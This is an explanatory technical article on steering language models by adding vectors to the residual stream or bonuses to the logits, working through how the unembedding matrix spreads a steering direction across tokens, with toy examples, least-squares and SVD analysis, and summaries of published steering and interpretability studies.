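# Steering a language model through its residual stream or through its logits: how the unembedding spreads a direction across tokens

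## Two places to intervene: the residual stream and the logits

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities, and a sampling rule picks the next token. Developers usually change a model's behaviour by training it further or rewriting its prompt. Steering instead alters the computation while the model runs, leaving the weights and prompt unchanged. It can add a vector partway through to the residual stream, the internal state that the layers pass along, or change the logits at the end. A single matrix, the unembedding, connects the residual stream to the logits.

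### From the prompt to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a widely used textbook, follows one prediction through such a stack using the prompt "Thanks for all the", which this section also uses. The model first looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which holds one vector of d numbers for every token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much early steering work, d is 1,600 and the vocabulary size V is 50,257.

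Each layer then reads the vector at every position, computes something from it and adds the result back. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a feedforward network (often called the MLP) works on each position separately. Since these components only add to the vector, researchers picture it as a stream running up through the layers, hence the name residual stream. In early layers the vector mostly represents the current token, and by the late layers it usually represents the next one.

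Before the model scores any tokens, a final normalisation rescales h, the last state at the final position. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the d entries of h, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned gain and offset to each entry. RMSNorm, common in newer models, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Most transformers normalise the input to each component rather than its output, so without this final step nothing would rescale what the last layer adds.

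The unembedding matrix W has one row, u_t, for each token t. The logit of a token is the dot product of its row with the normalised state:

z = W · Norm(h), or for a single token, z_t = u_t · Norm(h)

Many models reuse the embedding matrix as the unembedding matrix, so the same vector represents "fish" for both input and output. In GPT-2-XL, the 1,600 numbers in the residual-stream vector h determine the scores of all 50,257 tokens, so an edit to h meant for one token generally changes the scores of others as well.

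The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

P(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

All tokens share the same denominator, so it cancels when one compares two of them. What remains is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities, which equals the difference of the two logits:

log [P(a) / P(b)] = z_a − z_b

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens with logits 3, 2 and 0, and we add 2 to the logit of "help".

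| Token | Logit | Probability | Logit after the edit | Probability after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fish | 3 | 70.5% | 3 | 26.5% |
| help | 2 | 25.9% | 4 | 72.1% |
| shoes | 0 | 3.5% | 0 | 1.3% |

Before the edit, the log-odds of "fish" over "help" are 1, so "fish" is about 2.7 times as likely (e to the power 1). Adding 2 to the logit of "help" lowers these log-odds to −1. The log-odds of "fish" over "shoes" stay at 3, even though both tokens lose most of their probability to "help". Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding the same number to every logit changes nothing. A bonus of 2 multiplies a token's odds by about 7.4 in every context, but the change in its probability depends on its starting probability. The bonus takes "help" from 26% to 72%, and it would take a one-in-a-million token to about seven in a million.

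Sampling is the last step. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while top-k sampling draws from the k most probable. The model appends the chosen token to its input and runs again, so any edit that changes one choice also changes the input to every later step.

### Adding a vector to the residual stream

Residual-stream steering picks a layer ℓ and replaces the state there with a shifted one:

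h_ℓ becomes h_ℓ + αv

The vector v is the steering vector, and the number α sets the strength and sign of the shift. The remaining layers process the shifted state as they would any other. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that a fixed vector can be used in many contexts, but its effect on the output depends on the state it is added to and on the computation that follows.

The usual way to get v is a difference of means. One collects examples that show some trait and examples that do not, records h_ℓ on both, and subtracts:

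v = mean of h_ℓ over examples with the trait − mean of h_ℓ over examples without it

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, described the method that most later work follows. They took multiple-choice questions about a behaviour such as corrigibility (here, consenting to be changed) and made two copies of each, one ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other in the letter of the opposite answer. The copies differ by one token, so subtracting the activations at that token should cancel the topic, wording and format. Averaging the differences over hundreds of pairs reduces the noise and gives the vector v, which they added at run time at every position after the user's prompt.

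In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat with no system prompt, the average probability on the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 at a multiplier of +1 and 0.45 at −1. For sycophancy, the average changed little, from 0.63 without steering to 0.60 at +1 and 0.56 at −1. The researchers kept the multipliers small because larger ones made free-form answers worse, according to both GPT-4 and human readers.

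The recipe varies. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026), for example, averages activations over all the tokens of a response instead of taking them from one answer letter. Every version has the weakness that a difference of means picks up whatever separates the two groups, including differences that aren't wanted.

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering vectors built from multiple-choice questions follow the meaning of an answer or its letter. Their data labelled behaviours as taboo, normal or expected, and they built the vectors with A standing for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. Then they froze the vectors and shuffled the letters. With the original letters, steering widened the log-likelihood gap in favour of the target answer by 4.63, averaged over four models and after subtracting the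 effect of random vectors. When A meant expected, B taboo and C normal, the gap in favour of the old letter still widened by 3.00, while the gap in favour of the intended meaning shrank by 0.33, so the vector was largely steering towards letters. The effect appeared mainly in the later layers, and a component with 15.4% of the vector's squared length accounted for 96.3% of it. Results on two other datasets were mixed. On one, steering favoured the old letter over the intended meaning only on average across models, and on the other it favoured the meaning. The problem is therefore not universal, but a good steering score on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence that the vector encodes the trait.

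Even a vector that captures the trait on average can fail on particular inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, steered two chat models on 40 datasets and measured the logit of the wanted answer minus the logit of the unwanted one, which equals the log-odds between them. On several datasets, steering shifted this difference the wrong way for almost half the inputs. Although the team randomised the answer letters when building the vectors, many vectors still steered more easily towards one letter than the other.

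Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, offers a partial explanation for unreliable steering, based on 36 datasets and a Llama 2 model. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. When the directions vary widely, the mean difference represents each pair poorly, and one fixed v probably cannot steer reliably, whatever the value of α.

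### Adding numbers to the logits

A logit intervention waits until the model has finished and changes the scores:

z becomes z + b

The vector b has V entries, one for each token. In the simplest form, the entries are a fixed bonus δ for the chosen target tokens and zero for all others. The +2 on "help" was an edit of this kind. Such an edit needs no access to the layers, and only the softmax and the sampling rule come after it.

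An, Park and colleagues (2026) built a working method from little more than this in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*. They scored tokens by how unusually frequent they are in texts of a given kind, such as those for elementary readers. At each step, they added a constant to the logits of the highest-scoring tokens among those the model already ranked as likely. For reading level on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the best constant was 1.5, which multiplies the odds of a favoured token against an unfavoured one by about 4.5. More elaborate methods compute a new b at every step, often using a second model.

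### Reading a vector as a list of tokens

The unembedding W can multiply any vector of d numbers, including an internal state h_ℓ from the middle of the network. The result is a score for every token, as though the model had stopped at layer ℓ. Researchers call this the logit lens. Some versions apply the final normalisation first, and some follow with a softmax to get probabilities. In GPT-2, the middle layers give mostly sensible partial guesses, which often settle near the final answer well before the last layer.

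The logit lens works as well as it does because each layer adds to the stream instead of rewriting it, so later states tend to keep the coordinates of earlier ones. But *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions on models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where it seems to work, different layers may represent the same feature in different ways, which makes the output hard to interpret.

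The lens turns a steering vector v into W·v, which shows the tokens whose logits v would raise if it reached the unembedding unchanged and normalisation had no effect on it. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, applied the lens to vectors they had trained with reinforcement learning to improve a model's mathematics. For a vector added after the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the top token was "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37 between the vector and the token's row of W. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two directions agree. In a Llama model, the corresponding vector pointed weakly towards "Step" and "final", with similarities of 0.12 or less. The lens is most reliable at the last layer, because no later layer can transform the vector.

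### Where the methods came from

The idea of moving a model along a direction is older than today's language models. By 2016 researchers could make a generated face smile by shifting an image model's internal variables, and arithmetic on word vectors was already well known. One line of work on language models intervened at the output. An and colleagues trace it through several systems from 2021: GeDi reweighted next-token probabilities using a second language model as a classifier, FUDGE used a classifier that predicts whether an unfinished text will end up with the wanted attribute, and DExperts added the difference between the logits of an "expert" and an "anti-expert" model. The logit lens was introduced in 2020 as a tool for looking inside GPT-2. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) describe in *Steering off Course* how a method called DoLa later used the lens for control, by contrasting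 the last layer's token probabilities with those the lens reads off an earlier layer.

Researchers were also steering models through their internal states. In 2020, the Plug and Play Language Model used a separate classifier to adjust activations. In 2022, other researchers searched for steering vectors by gradient descent, which required a new optimisation for each vector. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that needs no optimisation, called activation addition. It runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts one set of activations from the other, and adds the scaled difference to the model's activations as it processes a new prompt.

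Adding a vector made from the prompt "weddings" to GPT-2-XL at the best layer raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%. Across a sample of web text, the vector shifted most tokens' probabilities modestly, some up and some down, and the tokens that gained the most were mainly about weddings. The contrastive version, which uses many prompt pairs, followed in December 2023 and appeared at a conference in 2024.

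By 2026 steering was a common tool. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, treat it as a reversible alternative to fine-tuning. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a difference-of-means vector to test what causes a frontier model's responses to go wrong. Other teams use steering to produce training signals for the model itself.

### Two edits, one set of scores

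Sampling depends on the residual stream only through the logits, so a vector added at layer 5 and a bonus added to the logits both act by changing token probabilities. At the very end of the network, the two methods are close to interchangeable. When Sinii and colleagues appended "To" to each prompt and ran the unsteered Qwen model, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector, which suggests that the vector was acting much like a logit bonus for one opening word.

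Both edits end as changes to the logits, but they can behave differently. A vector trained one layer earlier gave a larger gain, much of it through the last layer's feedforward network. In the Llama model, under greedy decoding, writing "Step" once at the start worked better than the last-layer vector, plausibly because the vector also kept acting at every later token. The unembedding is an obvious possible cause of such differences, since every residual-stream edit must pass through it and no logit edit does. But the final normalisation, the layers in between, the use of one fixed vector in every context and the quality of the vector could each explain some of them.

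## How one added direction changes every token's score

To isolate the effect of the unembedding, suppose that a steering vector reaches the last residual state unchanged, with no later layer reacting to it, and that the final normalisation rescales the steered state exactly as it would have rescaled the original. Neither assumption holds exactly. In general, as Braun writes out, we know only that the steered logits equal W times the steered model's final state. Under the two assumptions, a short formula gives the vector's direct effect, the part of its influence that comes through the unembedding alone.

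### The change in each logit

Most of LayerNorm is already linear. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by the learned gain are linear operations, and the learned offset is a constant that drops out when one compares the states before and after an edit. The exception is the division by the standard deviation, because adding αv to h changes the standard deviation too. Freezing that divisor at its original value makes the rest linear, so the mean subtraction, the gain and the divisor can all go into the rows of W. The same works for RMSNorm. With W standing for this adjusted matrix,

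Δz = W(h + αv) − Wh = αWv

or, for a single token,

Δz_t = α (u_t · v)

In this approximation, adding v changes the tokens' scores in the same proportions in every context, because the dot product of u_t and v doesn't depend on the state h. Only the overall size of the change varies, because the divisor varies. The dot product depends on the lengths of u_t and v and on the cosine similarity between them, so a token's score stays the same only if its row u_t is exactly perpendicular to v.

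The edit multiplies each token's probability by exp(α u_t · v), and the softmax then rescales the results to sum to 1. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives an exponential factor of this kind for a simplified language model. The log-odds of token a over token b change by α(u_a − u_b) · v, so any amount that v adds equally to both logits cancels.

Within this approximation, doubling α doubles every change, wanted or unwanted, so the ratio of spread to intended gain depends only on the direction of v. A later section shows that this does not hold for strong pushes.

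### Four tokens in two dimensions

Suppose a model has d = 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, whose unembedding rows all have length 1. We want to add a vector v that raises the logit of "cat" by 1 and leaves the logit of "the" unchanged. Raising "cat" by 1 requires the first coordinate of v to be 1, and leaving "the" unchanged requires the second to be 0, so v = (1, 0) is the only solution. The table shows how v affects all four tokens when their logits start equal, compared with adding 1 directly to the logit of "cat".

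| Token | Row of W | Logit change from v = (1, 0) | Probability after v | Probability after a logit bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | +1.0 | 41.9% | 47.5% |
| dog | (0.8, 0.6) | +0.8 | 34.3% | 17.5% |
| the | (0, 1) | 0 | 15.4% | 17.5% |
| tax | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | 8.5% | 17.5% |

"Dog" gains nearly as much as "cat" because their unembedding rows point in similar directions. The log-odds of "cat" over "dog" rise by only 0.2, while those of "cat" over "tax" rise by 1.6. The probability of "the" falls from 25% to about 15%, even though its logit doesn't change.

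If we instead want to raise "cat" by 1 without changing "dog", v must be (1, −4/3), which lowers "the" by about 1.33 and "tax" by about 1.67. These side effects fall on different tokens than before and are larger.

Even if we ignore the overall level of the logits, since only their differences count, no v makes "cat" gain 1 relative to each of the other three tokens. That would set three conditions on two numbers, and the conditions for "dog" and "the" alone force v = (−1, −2). The logits then change by −1 for "cat" and "tax" and by −2 for "dog" and "the". Adding 2 to all four, which doesn't affect the probabilities, turns this into +1 for "cat" and "tax" and 0 for the others, so the edit meant for "cat" favours "tax" by the same amount.

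The two-dimensional example exaggerates these effects, especially in the "tax" row. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) found that cosine similarities between input embeddings are mostly positive in almost all models, and that values near −1 seem to be unheard of. Real models also have thousands of dimensions in which to keep unrelated words apart. But they still have far more tokens than dimensions, so that part of the example carries over.

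### Most patterns of change are out of reach

In the toy model, choosing the score changes for two tokens determined the changes for the other two. In general, choosing the changes for d tokens whose rows of W are linearly independent determines the changes for the remaining V − d. This is because Wv is a weighted sum of the d columns of W, with the entries of v as the weights, and the d chosen changes fix those weights.

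Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, state the corresponding theorem for a model's ordinary outputs: the logits lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions within the V-dimensional logit space. The log-probabilities do too, once centred to remove the common shift. With d = 4,096 and V = 128,000, a logit intervention can set 128,000 numbers independently, whereas an edit to the residual stream can set only 4,096. A random pattern of token changes has zero probability of lying exactly in the smaller space.

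This limit can be measured from outside the model. Finlayson and colleagues reconstructed complete next-token distributions from the few top probabilities that a commercial model's API returned, and collected them until each new output was a combination of earlier ones. The number of outputs needed to reach that point gives d, which they estimated at about 4,096 for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, for under $1,000 in queries. Once they had enough outputs to map the subspace, they could also work out a full distribution from roughly d of its probabilities. The same limit applies to steering through the residual stream, which can only change the logits within that subspace.

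This limit on next-token predictions has been known since 2017 as the softmax bottleneck. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) looked for similar structure over longer stretches of text. They built large tables of logits, with a row for each prompt and a column for each pairing of a possible continuation with a next token, and found that low-rank matrices approximate these tables well across a wide range of models. The single-token limit doesn't imply this low-rank structure, which is absent at the start of training.

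A follow-up by the same researchers, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), reports that the approximation error on OLMo2, a one-billion-parameter model, is roughly proportional to rank^−0.1. A tenfold increase in rank therefore removes only about a fifth of the error. So the longer-range structure is approximate, and it describes what models produce without steering. This makes it plausible that steering is constrained over whole passages as well as single tokens, but the exact limit on steering comes from the single-token theorem.

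### The closest approximation to a change in one token

If a bonus for a single token is out of reach, the next best thing is the vector that comes closest to it. Let e_t be the wanted pattern, with 1 at token t and 0 everywhere else. Least squares picks the v that minimises the summed squared error ‖Wv − e_t‖², and the solution is

v* = (WᵀW)⁻¹ u_t

The logit changes it produces are Wv* = P e_t, where P = W(WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ is the matrix that projects any pattern onto the reachable subspace. Two properties of projections give the size of the result. Projecting twice is the same as projecting once, so the squared length of P e_t equals P_tt, the t-th diagonal entry of P. That number is therefore both the gain of the target token and the share of the wanted pattern's squared length that the edit captures. And the diagonal entries of a projection add up to the dimension of its subspace, here d (assuming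 that W has full rank). Averaged over all tokens,

mean of P_tt = d / V

For a residual stream of width d = 4,096 and a vocabulary of V = 128,000 tokens, d/V is 3.2%. The best available approximation to raising one token's logit by 1 and leaving the others unchanged raises that logit by 0.032 on average.

That sounds much worse than it is, because one can scale the vector up until the target gains the full 1. The other changes grow with it. Their squares then sum to 1/P_tt − 1, which is about 30 for a token with the average P_tt, and this total is shared among 127,999 tokens. The root-mean-square change per token is

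√[(V − d) / (d(V − 1))] ≈ 0.015

A change of 0.015 alters a token's odds by about 1.5%. As a check, in the toy model d/V is one half, and the least-squares vector for "cat" is (0.5, 0). Doubling that vector gives v = (1, 0), the one in the table.

The share captured and the size of the spread respond to different things, as a comparison of model sizes shows.

| Dimensions d | Vocabulary V | Share of the pattern captured (d/V) | Typical change in other tokens when the target gains 1 |
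|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 (GPT-2-XL) | 50,257 | 3.2% | 0.025 |
| 4,096 (Llama 2 7B) | 32,000 | 12.8% | 0.015 |
| 4,096 | 128,000 | 3.2% | 0.015 |
| 16,384 (the width of Llama 3.1 405B) | 128,000 | 12.8% | 0.007 |

Quadrupling the vocabulary at a fixed width divides the share by four but barely changes the typical disturbance, which is close to 1/√d. The last column is more useful for steering a model.

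*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses the same square root as a lower limit on how much vectors must overlap. If a space of d dimensions holds V vectors of length 1, some pair must overlap by at least that much. No training procedure could therefore produce equal-length token rows that all overlap by less than 0.015 at this size.

Rows pointing in random directions would come close to that ideal. Two random directions in d dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√d, or 0.0156 here, so adding the target's own row would do almost as well as the least-squares vector. *LLaCO* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on generating text by diffusion, calculates that the largest of about 130,000 independent normal draws averages 4.4 standard deviations, which would make the largest accidental gain about 0.07. A push strong enough to add 2 to the target's score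 would change the odds of a typical other token by about 3% and those of the most affected one by about 15%.

This idealised calculation uses the average P_tt of 0.032, but a token with a P_tt of 0.01 would cause nearly twice the spread. It gives every token equal weight, though a change to a token with a probability of one in a billion hardly matters. It also treats the rows as equally long. Liu and colleagues found that row lengths vary in real models but none is zero, so every token responds to some extent, and tokens with longer rows respond more. Allowing a common shift in all the scores changes the arithmetic very little, since it adds just one dimension to the 4,096.

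### Related tokens have related rows

The bigger departure from the ideal is that the unembedding's rows don't point in random directions. Tokens that fit the same contexts need high scores there, and the obvious way for a model to produce them is to give those tokens similar rows. *Probability Signature* (2025) supports this account, finding that the statistics of the training text capture the high similarities among both embedding and unembedding vectors.

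In the toy model, correlation between tokens makes some score changes easier to produce than others. The best approximation to raising "cat" alone captures 50% of the wanted pattern. The best approximation to raising "cat" and "dog" by 1 each captures 90%, using v = (0.9, 0.3), which adds 0.9 to both, adds 0.3 to "the" and subtracts 0.3 from "tax". Raising "cat" while lowering "dog" works worst, since the best approximation captures only 10% and moves "the" and "tax" three times as far as either target. A residual-stream edit can therefore easily shift a family of tokens together, but it is bad at separating tokens within the family.

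Liu and colleagues made the most direct measurement of how similar the rows are in real models, using the unembedding matrices of four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They normalised the rows and found that the mean squared overlap falls roughly as 1/d, as it would for random directions. They describe the data as quite noisy, and none of the four families is recent. Still, the result suggests that the average token is about as well separated from the rest as the idealised calculation assumes, at least in the larger models.

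Measurements on newer models mostly concern the input embeddings, which are the same matrix as the unembedding only in models that tie the two. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) compared the two matrices in several untied models and found that a token's input and output rows are largely perpendicular. For dozens of models, Guha also computed the mean of the pairwise cosines plus two standard deviations, a rough upper limit on the similarity of unrelated tokens. The table gives that figure for five tied models next to 2/√d, the value for random directions.

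| Model | d | Random directions | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 0.044 | 0.282 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 0.036 | 0.294 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 0.042 | 0.351 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 0.033 | 0.398 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4,608 | 0.029 | 0.090 |

Taken at face value, Guha's figures imply that steering four of these models towards one token would give many unrelated tokens a quarter or more of its gain, but part of this excess is harmless. Guha notes that in models with such high figures the average cosine is typically between 0.1 and 0.9, which means that the unembedding rows share a common component. Jia and colleagues show that if every row contains this component equally, it adds the same amount to every score and cancels in any comparison between tokens, but if the amount differs from token to token, it doesn't cancel. Guha's single figure doesn't separate the common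 part from the variation around it, so it puts only a loose upper limit on the spread that matters.

The same caution applies to the small Qwen2.5 models. Guha's figures for them are also far above the random level (0.36 against 0.07 for the smallest), which does not fit well with the 1/d trend that Liu and colleagues report for the family. A shared component may partly explain the mismatch.

Jia and colleagues also studied input embeddings, in more detail and across eight recent models. In Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't tie its embedding and unembedding matrices, 99.9% of token pairs have a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1. The standard deviation is 0.020, compared with 0.0156 for random directions. But a token's cosine with its nearest neighbour averages 0.34, about five times what chance would produce. Across the eight models, that average ranges from 0.23 to 0.49, and the number of neighbours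 with a cosine above 0.3 ranges from fewer than one per token to about twelve. Guha's comparison leaves the details uncertain, but if unembedding rows follow a similar pattern, adding one token's row changes most tokens' scores very slightly and a handful by much more.

The handful of close neighbours probably affects the text more. When the target gains 2, a neighbour with a cosine of 0.5 gains 1, which multiplies its odds by 2.7, and it is often a word that was already plausible in that position. Some neighbours are variants of the same word, such as the cluster of "cat", "Cat" and "cats" that Guha found. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) lists neighbours in GPT-2-medium, which ties its embedding and unembedding matrices. The neighbours of "Nissan" include Mazda, Hyundai and Toyota, and those of "2018" are mostly other years.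 Raising other car makers may suit someone who wants more talk of cars, but someone who adds a vector for "2018" to correct a date would also raise 2017 and 2019.

Lee and colleagues also approximated each row as a weighted average of its ten nearest neighbours, and found similar weights in Llama 3 models of different widths. Because the formula is linear, if u_t is roughly a weighted average of its neighbours' rows, then for any steering direction v, the change in token t's score is roughly the same weighted average of the changes in its neighbours' scores. How well this holds depends on how closely the averages reproduce the rows, which the agreement of weights between models doesn't establish.

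### Vectors that match no token's row

So far the steering vector has been a token's own row, or something close to it. Vectors in practical use come from mean activations and have no particular reason to line up with any row. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) averaged activations over passages in which a model backtracked or expressed uncertainty, then subtracted the average over all their data. They avoided early layers where the vectors correlated strongly with token embeddings, because those vectors captured particular words rather than the behaviour.

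The formula shows what a difference of means does to the logits. If one takes the averages at the final state and keeps the normalisation's divisor fixed, then

Wv = mean logits over examples with the trait − mean logits over examples without it

Adding v raises the score of every token that scores higher on average in the first group of contexts, whatever the reason. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* analyses essentially this case, where the size of each token's increase is set by how much more the first group favours it. If the two groups also differ in topic, or in the letter of the answer, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the scores of the tokens for that topic or letter change too. The choice of examples puts such a difference into v, and the unembedding passes it on to the logits.

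The less v aligns with the target's row, the more it changes other tokens' scores for the same gain in the target's. Let c be the cosine between v and the target's row, and suppose that v is random with respect to all the other rows. When the target gains 1, the others change by about 1/(c√d), which is 0.016 for c = 1 and d = 4,096. For the last-layer vectors of Sinii and colleagues, whose best cosines were 0.37 in the Qwen model and 0.12 in the Llama model, the spread would be about 0.045 and 0.13, roughly three and eight times the spread from using the token's own row. In the Llama model, the unrelated token that gained most would gain more than half as much as the target. On these assumptions the choice of direction matters more than the width of the model, because going from 4,096 to 16,384 dimensions only halves the spread.

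The estimate treats only one token as intended, though, which is wrong for most steering vectors. The Qwen vector's closest rows included several variants of "To", along with "So" and "For", all natural ways to begin a step in a solution. Lee and colleagues projected vectors for short-sighted choices, taken from Llama 3 models, onto the unembedding and found words such as "simpler", "shorter" and "immediate". For the reversed vectors, at a later layer, they found "wait" and "delay". These words appeared alongside fragments with no evident connection, such as "ikk" and "imity". A vector for patience ought to raise both "wait" and "delay", so neither should count as spread from the other. The fragments are better candidates for real spread, but they usually matter only if they were already likely enough for the model to sample them.

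## Which directions the unembedding amplifies, hides or focuses

Two steering vectors of the same length can change the logits by very different amounts and in very different patterns. One may act mainly on a few tokens, while another raises the logits of about half the vocabulary and lowers the rest. The estimates of spread so far ignored these differences, except for how closely a direction matches the target token's row. The singular value decomposition of W measures the amount, and a few statistics of the entries of Wv describe the pattern.

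### How strongly W amplifies each direction

The singular value decomposition (SVD) sorts the directions of the residual stream by how much W stretches them. It starts here from the adjusted W of the previous section, which already includes the final normalisation's gain and divisor. Subtracting from each column its average over the vocabulary removes any change that all tokens share. The decomposition then proceeds in steps:

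1. Among all vectors of length 1, find the one, q₁, that W turns into the longest vector of logit changes. The length of Wq₁ is the first singular value, σ₁.
2. Divide Wq₁ by σ₁. The result, a₁, is a pattern of changes over the V tokens, scaled to length 1.
3. Repeat the search among vectors perpendicular to q₁, then among those perpendicular to both q₁ and q₂, and so on until no dimensions remain.

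Every steering vector is a sum of components along these directions, so

Wv = σ₁(q₁ · v)a₁ + σ₂(q₂ · v)a₂ + … + σ_d(q_d · v)a_d

W multiplies each component of v by its singular value and adds up the matching patterns. Because the patterns are perpendicular, the squared length of Wv is the sum of the terms σᵢ²(qᵢ · v)². For a given length, a vector along q₁ moves the logits furthest and one along q_d moves them least.

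The four-token model from the previous section has two singular values, 1.41 and 0.45. The table shows how a vector of length 1 along each singular direction changes the logits. The last column leaves out a rise of 0.67 that all four tokens share.

| Token | Strong direction (0.89, −0.45) | Weak direction (0.45, 0.89) |
|---|---|---|
| cat | +0.89 | −0.22 |
| dog | +0.45 | +0.22 |
| the | −0.45 | +0.22 |
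| tax | −0.89 | −0.22 |

The first vector moves the logits about three times as far as the second. But if the context leaves only "cat" and "dog" as plausible next words, each with a probability of one half, both vectors change the log-odds between those words by 0.45, in opposite directions, so they alter the prediction by the same amount. A singular value gives every token equal weight, including tokens that are unlikely to appear.

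### The dark space and the near-null space

Early work on the directions with the smallest singular values looked for uses other than choosing the next token. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, applied the SVD to the unembeddings of three Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In each, one singular value is much larger than the rest, and its direction closely tracks how common a token is. The other singular values form a long tail that drops only at the very end. Cancedda divided the directions into twenty equal bands by singular value and called the lowest band dark, by analogy with dark matter.

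Some feedforward networks in the early layers add vectors that lie mostly in this dark space. Removing the dark components after those layers damaged predictions more than removing random directions did, and Cancedda traced the damage to the attention sink. Attention weights must sum to 1, so when an attention head has nothing useful to bring in from earlier tokens, it puts most of its weight on the special token that opens every text. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one early feedforward network gives that token a very large, almost entirely dark vector, which attracts this weight and has little effect on the logits.

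Cancedda then swapped the dark components between texts, and the extra damage disappeared. The swap leaves the opening token unchanged, because its state is the same in every text. Filtering the opening token alone brought the damage back. Cancedda concluded that the dark space mainly serves the attention sink.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found a more extreme case in GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. The singular values of W fall to nearly zero at about the 755th, so W almost erases roughly a dozen directions. Several neurons in the last layer have unusually large output weights that lie almost entirely in this near-null space. Training normally shrinks weights that do nothing, so the size of these weights suggested that they had some use.

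These entropy neurons work through the final normalisation. Lengthening h in a direction that W erases changes no logit directly, but it raises the divisor, which shrinks all the differences between logits. This flattens the probabilities and usually leaves the top token in place. A steering vector with a component in such a direction can therefore change the model's confidence without favouring any token. When Stolfo and colleagues held the divisor fixed, the entropy neurons lost much of their effect on the loss, while randomly chosen neurons kept theirs. They found entropy neurons in several model families, up to Llama 2 7B.

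### Small logit changes that decide between likely tokens

Both findings are compatible with the idea that the smallest singular directions hardly matter for which token comes next. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested that idea on ten base models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion. Each model read 1,024 web passages of 128 tokens. Xu replaced the part of the final state in the bottom 5% of directions with its average over other passages, which removed the information specific to each passage from those directions. For comparison, Xu made changes of the same length in random subspaces.

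The changes in the bottom band moved the logits less than the random changes did, as expected from their singular values. But in every model they changed the predicted distribution several times as much as the random changes did, on average (3.5 and 4.1 times in the two Qwen models). They replaced the most probable token in 25% to 48% of passages, compared with 10% to 29% for the random changes.

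The explanation is the one in the toy example. Write Δ_a for the change in token a's logit. Then

squared logit distance = (1/V) Σ (Δ_a − Δ_b)²

change in the prediction ≈ ½ Σ P(a)P(b)(Δ_a − Δ_b)²

where both sums run over all pairs of tokens. The first sum counts every pair equally, and almost every pair contains a token that was never likely. The second sum gives nearly all its weight to pairs of likely tokens.

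Xu found that likely tokens differ along the bottom band much more than tokens in the vocabulary as a whole do. On web text cut off after 8 or 32 tokens, the band held 18% to 28% of the squared difference between the unembedding rows of the two most probable tokens, despite containing only 5% of the directions. Most of this comes from token frequency, since pairs of common tokens differ there far more than random pairs do. The two most probable tokens in a given context differ there somewhat more than pairs of common tokens.

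The effect occurs only when the context leaves a few clear candidates for the next token. Raising the softmax temperature spreads the probability over more tokens, and at a temperature of 8 the bottom-band changes affected the prediction less than a third as much as random ones. Even at the normal temperature, the bottom-band change in the median passage raised the loss by about as much as a random change, and the worst tenth of passages accounted for most of the average excess over random changes.

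HARP, a 2026 method for detecting hallucinations, removes nearly the same directions, and its developers reported that the top-ranked tokens mostly kept their ranks. Xu repeated that removal in Llama 3.1 8B and compared it with random removals of equal length. The original top token stayed first in 47% of passages after the HARP removal and in 68% after the random ones.

These results show that a direction can matter even if its singular value is small. They don't show that the bottom band matters most, because in nine of the ten models removing the top band raised the loss at least as much. The word "dark" also exaggerates how little these directions affect the logits. In Xu's models the squared singular values of the bottom band average 31% to 41% of the overall mean, so a push along the band moves the logits roughly 60% as far as a push in a random direction. Only two or three directions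 in each Qwen model affect the logits nearly as little as those in the near-null space of GPT-2 Small.

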